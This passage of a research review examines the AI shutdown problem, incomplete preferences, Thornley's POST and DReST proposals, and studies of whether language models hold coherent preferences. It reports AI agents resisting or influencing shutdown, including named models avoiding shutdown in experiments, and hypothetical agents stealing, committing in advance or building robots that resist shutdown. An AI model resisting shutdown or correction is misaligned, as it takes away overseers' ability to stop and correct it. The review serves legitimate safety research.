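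The agent must therefore lack a preference between shutting down and carrying on. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them, but then a slightly better or worse plan is enough to give it a preference. Suppose that an agent wants to make paperclips and is indifferent between shutting down now (S) and a plan that makes 100 of them (A). Another plan, A+, makes 101. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, transitivity implies that it prefers A+ to S, so it will resist shutdown whenever it could carry out A+. If its best plan makes only 99 paperclips, it will seek shutdown instead.

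A useful agent has to prefer A+ to A. To satisfy the other two conditions, it must also have no preference between S and either plan. These are Nora's preferences with S in place of Ayr, and they violate negative transitivity by design.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is a complete course of events for the agent, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. Thornley wants to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

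1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose each. When a POST agent chooses among trajectories whose outcomes are certain, it picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

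This seems to imply that the agent will resist shutdown some of the time. Thornley answers that, outside training, agents choose between lotteries rather than between guaranteed trajectories. A competent agent gives every trajectory length some probability whichever action it takes, because a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever evidence arrived later. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same lengths with different odds, which Thornley calls same-length lotteries.

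POST concerns trajectories, so it has to be extended to lotteries. The extended condition is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers could train agents to satisfy it directly, but it also follows from POST and three other conditions:

- Negative dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
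- Acyclicity: its strict preferences never form a cycle.
- Non-arbitrariness: if the agent has any preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it prefers F to G whenever F is very likely to give a better trajectory and can't give a worse one.

Negative dominance rules out preferences between lotteries with no trajectory lengths in common. The other two conditions rule out preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths, as the following table shows. The three states are equally likely, and each cell gives the money the agent earns and the trajectory's length.

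| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, A and B have the same length and A earns more. In the third, their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between them. If a two-thirds chance counts as very likely, non-arbitrariness requires the agent to prefer A to B. The same reasoning requires it to prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which is a cycle. The agent therefore cannot have preferences of this kind. A stricter standard for "very likely" would require a longer table but would not avoid the cycle.

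Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy all three conditions by default, but negative dominance is doubtful. The woman with the Fabergé egg violates it because she prefers neither the egg nor the album to $3,400, but prefers a coin toss between them to the cash. Any agent that compares expected values on several utility functions and has preferences like hers also violates it.

### Refusing to pay for better odds

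The argument also needs a principle about paying to change probabilities. Suppose an ice-cream shop is giving you a free cone, a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. The seller offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar, and you decline. Thornley generalises this into a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts: an agent that has no preference between some outcomes will prefer not to pay to make one of them more likely. He expects training to instil this condition, because developers will penalise an agent that spends a user's money this way.

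This condition and the one about same-length lotteries imply Neutrality. Suppose that X and Y are any same-length lotteries, and that X is at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one. The agent then always chooses X, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but makes a longer trajectory much more likely.

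| Option | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 1 paperclip with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips in both comparisons. Thornley argues that nearly every real case has this structure, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. If the agent also never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, it will not resist in any such case.

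This looks like a familiar mistake, which the philosopher James Joyce illustrates with a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you would rather not have paid, but you should pay because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that the cases differ because you prefer paying and keeping the windscreen to saving $10 and losing it, whereas the POST agent doesn't prefer a long trajectory with two paperclips to a short one with one.

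The reply shows that the agent isn't acting against a preference, but a preferential gap alone does not commit it to allowing shutdown. Suppose Nora can have a free ticket with a 90% chance of Cork and a 10% chance of Ayr, or pay €5 to reverse the odds. With the scores used earlier, the free ticket is worth 470 on her first utility function and 230 on her second, while the reversed ticket is worth 225 and 465 after the €5 payment. She has a preferential gap between the tickets, so the Caprice Rule lets her pay. If an agent's gaps came from utility functions that disagreed in this way about longer trajectories, the same rule would let it resist shutdown. Thornley's proposal therefore has a substantial further requirement, that the agent refuse to pay for better odds, and it depends on training to produce that refusal.

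### An agent that disregards its chances of shutdown

Neutrality does not tell an agent whether to invest. Suppose that it can earn $1 for its user now, or nothing now and $3 in the next period. Taking the dollar is better if it shuts down before the next period, and investing is better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, on which the agent always chooses X over Y if

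Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ).

Here Xᵢ is what X gives the agent if it shuts down after i periods, and uᵢ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

For each length, the agent's preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Adding utilities across lengths also requires a common scale, but the agent never compares a short trajectory with a long one. Developers can set this scale with lotteries over both lengths. Suppose one lottery has an equal chance of a short trajectory worth $1 and a long one worth nothing, and another has an equal chance of a short trajectory worth nothing and a long one worth $1. If developers train the agent to be indifferent between these lotteries, an extra dollar counts equally at both lengths.

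The investment example illustrates the proof. Let M be a lottery in which the trajectory is equally likely to be short or long, and which pays nothing if it is short and $2.60 if it is long.

1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to M, because the two are equal if it shuts down early and investing pays more if it doesn't.
2. Change M so that it pays $1.30 at either length. A dollar counts equally at both lengths, so the agent is indifferent to the change.
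3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the changed lottery to taking the dollar, which pays $1 at either length.
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

With more than two lengths, one makes several such changes, which requires a weak version of independence.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over same-length lotteries. If it faces only those options after training, its choices will satisfy negative transitivity. The gaps in its preferences between trajectories of different lengths still affect its behaviour indirectly. Developers create these gaps by offering it such trajectories in training, and as a result it later disregards its chances of shutdown. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect those chances, although its beliefs about them may be accurate.

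### When might the agent still resist?

A neutral agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Engineers can guard against this by giving the agent several independent shutdown mechanisms. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and that creating a different kind of agent would probably require a training process that people could notice.

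In other cases, Neutrality+ can require the paperclip agent to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent would treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips. Resisting would score 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown would score 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, that attempt raises the agent's chance of a longer trajectory from 0.1 to 0.1001. This reply depends on what the agent would infer from surviving, which its designers may not control.

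An agent can also "manage the news" by committing itself in advance. Suppose that it will earn $2 in the first two periods and then face one of two equally likely situations:

- It continues for a third period but earns nothing in it.
- It could earn $3 in the third period, but has an 80% chance of shutting down first.

Before it learns which situation it is in, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only in the profitable one, reducing the chance of shutdown there from 80% to 20%. A two-period trajectory is still worth $2, but the average value of a three-period trajectory rises from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent will build the robot if it is free. Thornley replies that commitments cost something, and that the agent would decline at a price of $1. But with these numbers, it would still build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents.

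For similar reasons, neutral agents violate independence, and Gustafsson has a money pump argument against agents that violate it. Thornley accepts that this might prompt an agent to change its preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks a neutral agent would make no effort to hide them, because it wouldn't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown.

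### Training agents to vary their choices

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested whether training could produce this pattern in simple agents. The agents moved around small grids and collected coins, and could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent plays the same grid many times, and on run i the reward for a coin of value c is

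λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one, and the other factor penalises repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in its first two runs. On the third run, the best long run earns 0.9 and the best short one about 1.11. The runs look identical to the agent, so it can't alternate deliberately and does best by choosing at random.

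The researchers used two measures. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

which with two lengths runs from 0, when the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, when it chooses each half the time. The usefulness score is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The simple agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

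Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks, which can be tested on grids they haven't seen. The paper's June version reports neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 for DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. On new grids, these agents were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice keeps agents from learning the details of particular grids too closely.

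They also trained two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options: the best and worst short trajectories, and the best and worst long ones. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task.

A further 500 prompts tested Neutrality itself. In each, the model could either leave its chances of shutdown unchanged or make a longer trajectory more likely. The second option always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each trajectory length, as resisting does in the paperclip example. The models had not been trained on prompts that involved probabilities.

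| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

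In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompts specified that the model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

### Gaps or mere randomness?

A high neutrality score does not show that a model has preferential gaps. Before any DReST training, Llama already scored 0.709, close to the scores of the trained grid agents. An indifferent agent might also choose at random. To pass the sweetening test, a model must keep varying its choice of trajectory length when one length becomes more attractive, while still preferring the better of two trajectories of the same length.

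The usefulness scores show that the models almost never chose the worst trajectory of either length, so they did not simply become erratic. Indifference also does not easily explain an even split between lengths if the split persists when the longer trajectory offers more. In one grid, for example, the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one collects a coin worth 4, yet the reward function favours an even split between them.

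The results on prompts about influencing shutdown are better evidence of the behaviour that matters. If training had only made the models more random, their probability of influencing shutdown should have moved towards 0.5. Qwen's fell from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama's began below 0.5 and fell further.

The researchers also ran three control tests of 200 prompts each. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score for each length, was close to indifferent when it left the score unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered the score. Llama still tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so improved the score for each length. It may have learned not to influence shutdown, which is safe in these tests but does not match the preferences the theory describes.

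Neutrality also requires an agent never to sacrifice anything for better odds. Averaged over the prompts, the trained models still assigned a probability of 23% to 30% to influencing shutdown. That is a large improvement, but an agent that resisted so often would not reliably allow itself to be shut down. The researchers plan to test more complex agents.

### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad objects that DReST agents have a high "safety tax" in lost performance. In his example, an agent shuts down after two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent does so only half the time and otherwise collects only what it can in two steps. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score measures performance only against what was possible given the length they chose. Adding coins that can be reached only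 in a longer run increases the loss without limit.

Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evading them. Thornley's reply to the windscreen example, that the agent has no preference for the longer run, applies here too. But that reply answers a charge of irrationality, and Thorstad's complaint is that the agent's users do prefer the longer run.

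The objection also applies to agents that choose between lotteries. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can work or steal.

| Option | Balance if it shuts down early | Balance if it shuts down late | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

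The agent always steals, because stealing earns a dollar more however long the agent runs. It ignores that stealing will almost certainly lead people to shut it down, which reduces the expected balance by $97.

Thornley accepts this drawback but considers it limited, because the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it. If retraining makes the agent care enough about the law to lower the value of stealing by $2, it will work instead. Retraining can correct other reckless behaviour too. This is a good answer when the damage is a stolen dollar, but it does not help if the agent does something irreversible before anyone can stop it.

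Neutral agents need not be reckless about dangers other than shutdown. A trajectory's length depends only on the shutdown signal, so a robot that has been hit by a car may still have a long trajectory. Suppose a robot will shut down after four periods whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an equal chance of scoring 4 or 0, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it scores 3, so it waits.

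### Putting obedience first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* solves the shutdown problem by giving up continuity. It models shutdown as an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. If the person is fully rational, the robot always leaves her in control. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves her in control only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

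In this model, the incomplete preferences are the human's. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, a robot that assumes her preferences are complete will mistake her varying choices for irrationality, and may then have less reason to defer to her.

For shutdown itself, the paper first assumes that the person's preferences about the instruction and about the task are independent. The robot's utility is then the sum of one term for the instruction and one for the task, so a valuable enough task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. A larger penalty for disobedience only raises how valuable the task must be. The paper therefore gives the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because one difference in value counts as infinitely larger than another.

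An agent can put obedience first in this way without having any preferential gaps. But the paper acknowledges that this kind of priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. It may also make an agent useless under uncertainty. If every action has some small chance of leading to disobedience, the agent will always choose the action with the smallest chance, however little it achieves.

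Thornley's proposal can work with a weaker aversion to disobedience than a maximiser would need. Developers will probably train agents to dislike resisting shutdown anyway, but the dislike may turn out to be weak and inconsistent. A maximiser would resist despite it if its task were valuable enough. For a neutral agent, even a slight dislike makes resisting worse at each trajectory length, which is normally enough to rule it out.

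### How hard is the shutdown problem?

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is hard in the cases that matter most, where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, it does, although it would otherwise prefer to eat it. Thornley's theorem leaves out such requests. An agent that receives one should become more confident that carrying on would be disastrous. If it cares at all about what people want, it also has a reason not to tamper with the button after they have asked it to stop, contrary to one of the theorem's assumptions. Thorstad grants that agents may not always do what people want, but says the same is true of his dog, which still won't eat him.

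Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however that function treats new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would then be no more likely to leave an albino snake alone than to steal it. Thorstad replies that current AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

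The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Most models resisted more when the instruction came from the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it came from the user. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions account for much of the behaviour, and notes that none of the tasks involved serious harm.

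These criticisms show that the theorems do not by themselves predict that AI systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are less damaging to POST, which Thornley intends as a safeguard in case an agent does not care what people want. Such an agent would have no reason to heed even a clear request. The safeguard is useful only if developers can instil POST more reliably than good values. Thornley expects that they can, because POST is a simple condition and the length of a trajectory is easy to observe and reward. The DReST experiments have not yet tested this by comparing how well POST and its alternatives carry over to new situations.

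## Do today's language models have complete and transitive preferences?

When researchers make large language models choose between very different outcomes, the models mostly choose as if they had a single ranking. The ranking is less steady among outcomes of the same kind, and it changes with the task the model is performing. Researchers don't yet know whether the models have complete preferences, because most experiments force them to pick an option, and a forced choice doesn't show whether the model was indifferent between the options or had a preferential gap between them. In these studies, a preference is a pattern in a model's answers and does not imply that the model wants anything.

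### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility.

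They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

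The researchers used three measures of coherence:

- For completeness, they measured how confidently a model chose one outcome over another across repetitions and both orders.
- For transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle.
- For the overall fit, they checked how often the fitted utilities predicted a model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

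Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also did better on all three measures. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When they could answer freely instead of picking a letter, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

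A cycle rate below 1% is low, given that a model choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time (two of the eight possible patterns among three options are cycles). Nora would produce them at the same rate if she tossed a coin whenever she had no preference. She would always choose Cork with the voucher (Cork+) over Cork, and one time in four she would complete a cycle by choosing Cork over Ayr and Ayr over Cork+. So if a model chooses at random when it has no preference, a cycle rate below 1% means that fewer than about 4% of the sampled sets can be like Nora's holidays.

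This is weaker evidence against gaps than it seems. Many of the 500 outcomes, which include an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, differ so much in value that few agents would hesitate between them. A model could also have many gaps but no cycles if it always settled the gaps by the same arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order.

Confidence is a poor measure of completeness for a similar reason. Ian has complete preferences, but he is indifferent between Cork and Ayr, so he might choose each half the time and get the lowest possible score. A traveller with a gap in his preferences would get the highest score if he always chose the holiday that came first alphabetically. Mazeika and colleagues call confidence a proxy, and acknowledge that greater decisiveness might reflect a random arrangement of preferences. The fit to a utility function is meant to rule that out.

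### Newer models and different tasks

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. The models also passed checks for transitivity.

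Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%. The coherence argument is about agents whose preferences guide what they do, so a consistent ranking of hypothetical outcomes is not enough to show that the argument applies to these models.

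The rankings also depend on context. Mazeika and colleagues had found them stable across seven languages, several wordings and long stretches of irrelevant computer code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes.

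The models' broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were largest for animals, human lives and the model's own future. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models. When its task was a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, compared with none when it had no task.

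The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another were even less stable. *Utility Engineering* had drawn attention for its estimate of one such rate, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues found that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

These shifts are evidence against a single ranking across all contexts, but a model could still have complete and transitive preferences within each one. The task may also change what the model is choosing, just as staying at home could be cowardly or not for Maurice, depending on the alternative. When a model picks an option for a Reddit post, its choice may reflect what such a post would normally say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects.

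### One noisy ranking or several?

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent choices as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, how funny jokes were, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

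Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then

P(x, z) ≥ max(P(x, y), P(y, z)).

Choices must meet this condition if they come from one set of scores with the same kind of random noise added to each. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than such noise could explain. The choices remained significantly intransitive with the wording and order held fixed.

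Chawla and colleagues present this as evidence against the approach in *Utility Engineering*, but the Thurstonian model in that paper lets noise differ between outcomes, so it can violate the condition even with a single ranking. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The formula then gives 84% for x over y, 63% for y over z, and only 75% for x over z.

A cycle among majority choices would be stronger evidence, because the formula always favours the outcome with the higher mean. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. This is one of 19,600 possible sets of three, so it does not show how common such cycles are.

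The researchers propose instead that a model picks one of several rankings at random each time it answers, then applies it with some noise. Similarly, the student's adviser seemed to choose in a cycle because her ranking depended on the day. Allowing up to five rankings generally predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. For the runaway car, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings, whereas Gemma 4 31B needed only one.

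A model's different rankings don't necessarily represent different sets of values, because some models' comparisons of city populations, a question of fact, also took more than one ranking to describe. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers describe this as structured confusion. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

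### Models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models of 2023 and 2024 on tasks such as comparing summaries. They measured how often:

- a model's choices among five items contained no cycle;
- it made the same choice when they swapped the two items;
- it reversed its choice when they reversed the question, for example by asking which summary was worse.

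The table gives some of the results for judging how coherent summaries were.

| Model | No cycle among five | Same choice after swapping | Choice reversed with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 93.1% | 72.8% | 84.9% |

Random choices among five items would avoid a cycle only about 12% of the time, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns are rankings. They would score 50% on the other two measures. Mistral-7B did well at avoiding cycles but not much better than chance on the other measures, so transitive choices need not reflect a stable judgement. For example, if each pair appears only once, with its items in the order of a fixed list, a judge that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking.

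Asking models to reason step by step made them less transitive. On the same task, GPT-3.5 fell from 82.5% to 63.3% and Deepseek-chat-v2 from 93.1% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may introduce a different standard for each comparison. People who choose by several criteria can also produce cycles if a different criterion decides each choice.

Cycles matter in practice because developers often rank models by comparing each one with the same baseline. Suppose a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. With A as the baseline, C beats it and B loses, so C ranks first. With B as the baseline, A beats it and C loses, so C ranks last. According to Chawla and colleagues, Yi Xu and colleagues found that the judges' rankings depended on the baseline.

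*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that turn a person's description of their preferences into dollar amounts. To pass, the amounts must fit a single dollar value for each item. If x is worth $3 more than y, and y is worth $3 more than z, then x should be worth $6 more than z. A judgement of $5 would fail, even though the ranking is transitive. The inconsistency reported in the title therefore does not by itself show that the models' choices form cycles.

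### What a forced choice hides

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues, who noticed this pattern, interpret it as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt requires a letter. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the utility model then predicts the language models' other choices much better.

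This supports their claim that a fixed letter can mean that the model has no preference, but a model with a preferential gap could answer in the same way. Other procedures also remove the distinction. When Zhou and Ackerman could not read a model's answer as a choice, they counted it as half a vote for each option. If a model had said that the two outcomes were impossible to compare, they would therefore have recorded a tie.

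In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, first in the abstract and then in dilemmas that set one value against another. The models could choose an option or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". In the abstract comparisons, they gave one of the two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case, while Llama models mostly continued to choose an option.

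How well a model's stated values seemed to match its choices depended on which answers it was allowed to give. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose in every case, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral in the abstract comparisons, because the researchers then ignored its weakest preferences. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few choices were left to rank. So forced choices can make a model's preferences look more complete than they are. But a neutral answer doesn't establish that a preference is missing, since "Equal Preference" suggests indifference and "Depends" may only mean that the model needs more information.

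A similar problem affects training data. People choose between two of a model's answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers. People can't mark the two answers as incomparable, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that their choices may then appear to violate both asymmetry and negative transitivity. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent incomparability either.

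Even with better data, models might fill gaps in people's preferences with their own assumptions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OSS-120B by giving them an agent's ranking of single items and asking which of two bundles the agent would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if the other contained 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. This is evidence about how well models interpret preferences given to them, not about whether their own preferences have gaps.

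### How a good fit can conceal a gap

A Thurstonian model can fit Nora's choices almost perfectly by treating her gap as noise in the utility of Ayr. Suppose the mean utilities are 0 for Cork, 1 for Cork+ and 0.5 for Ayr, and the variances are 0.04 for both Cork options and 100 for Ayr. The formula then predicts that she will choose Cork+ over Cork more than 99.9% of the time, Cork+ over Ayr 52% of the time, and Cork over Ayr 48% of the time.

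Adding a dinner voucher to Ayr (Ayr+) exposes the problem. Nora would always choose Ayr+ over Ayr, so the two versions must have little noise compared with the difference between their means. But they must have a lot of noise if her choices between Ayr and Cork are to stay near 50% with or without the voucher. No choice of means and variances meets both requirements. Experimenters should therefore improve each option in turn and check the choice rates themselves instead of relying on the overall fit.

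### The sweetening test for a language model

Suppose researchers ask a model whether to give $1 million to a museum (A) or to a park (B), and it chooses each about half the time. They then add $1,000 to one grant or the other. The table uses invented numbers to show how we would expect the model to choose if it were indifferent and if it had a preferential gap.

| Choice | If the model is indifferent | If it has a gap |
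|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over A | 95% | 95% |
| B+ over B | 95% | 95% |
| A+ over B | 95% | 50% |
| B+ over A | 95% | 50% |

If the model has one utility function and equal noise on every option, an even split between A and B means they have the same utility. A+ should then beat B exactly as often as it beats A. If A+ instead beats B only about 50% of the time, the model is behaving as though it has a gap. The second and third rows are necessary because a model that ignored the extra $1,000 would also stay at 50%.

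With 400 independent answers to each question, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to tell 95% from 50%. Researchers would need to let the model's answers vary at random. Zhou and Ackerman, like Mahajan and colleagues, used settings that normally make a model repeat the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating a question under those settings would not measure how often the model chooses each option. Researchers should also report results separately for each order of the options, because a model that always answers "A" produces an even split when the two orders are combined.

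The closest thing to this test in *Utility Engineering* is an example with GPT-4o. Offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it was indifferent at $3,000. But the steps are too large to show this, because most gaps disappear if one option improves enough. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should have taken the money at $3,010, whereas with a gap it might have kept answering "A" at $3,500 or $4,000.

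Zhou and Ackerman's results provide part of what the test needs. Within each religion, country or species, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so the models do respond to that kind of improvement. The results don't show whether a small increase in the number saved in one group also changes a close choice between two groups. Apart from the work on agents that researchers trained to have gaps in their preferences, none of the experiments described here tests whether an even split stays even when one option is slightly improved.

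If the choice rate stayed at 50%, the model might have a gap each time it answers, or it might switch between complete rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose. If half its answers come from a ranking that puts the museum far ahead and half from one that puts the park far ahead, adding $1,000 to one option won't change which option comes first in either ranking, so the rate will stay at 50%.

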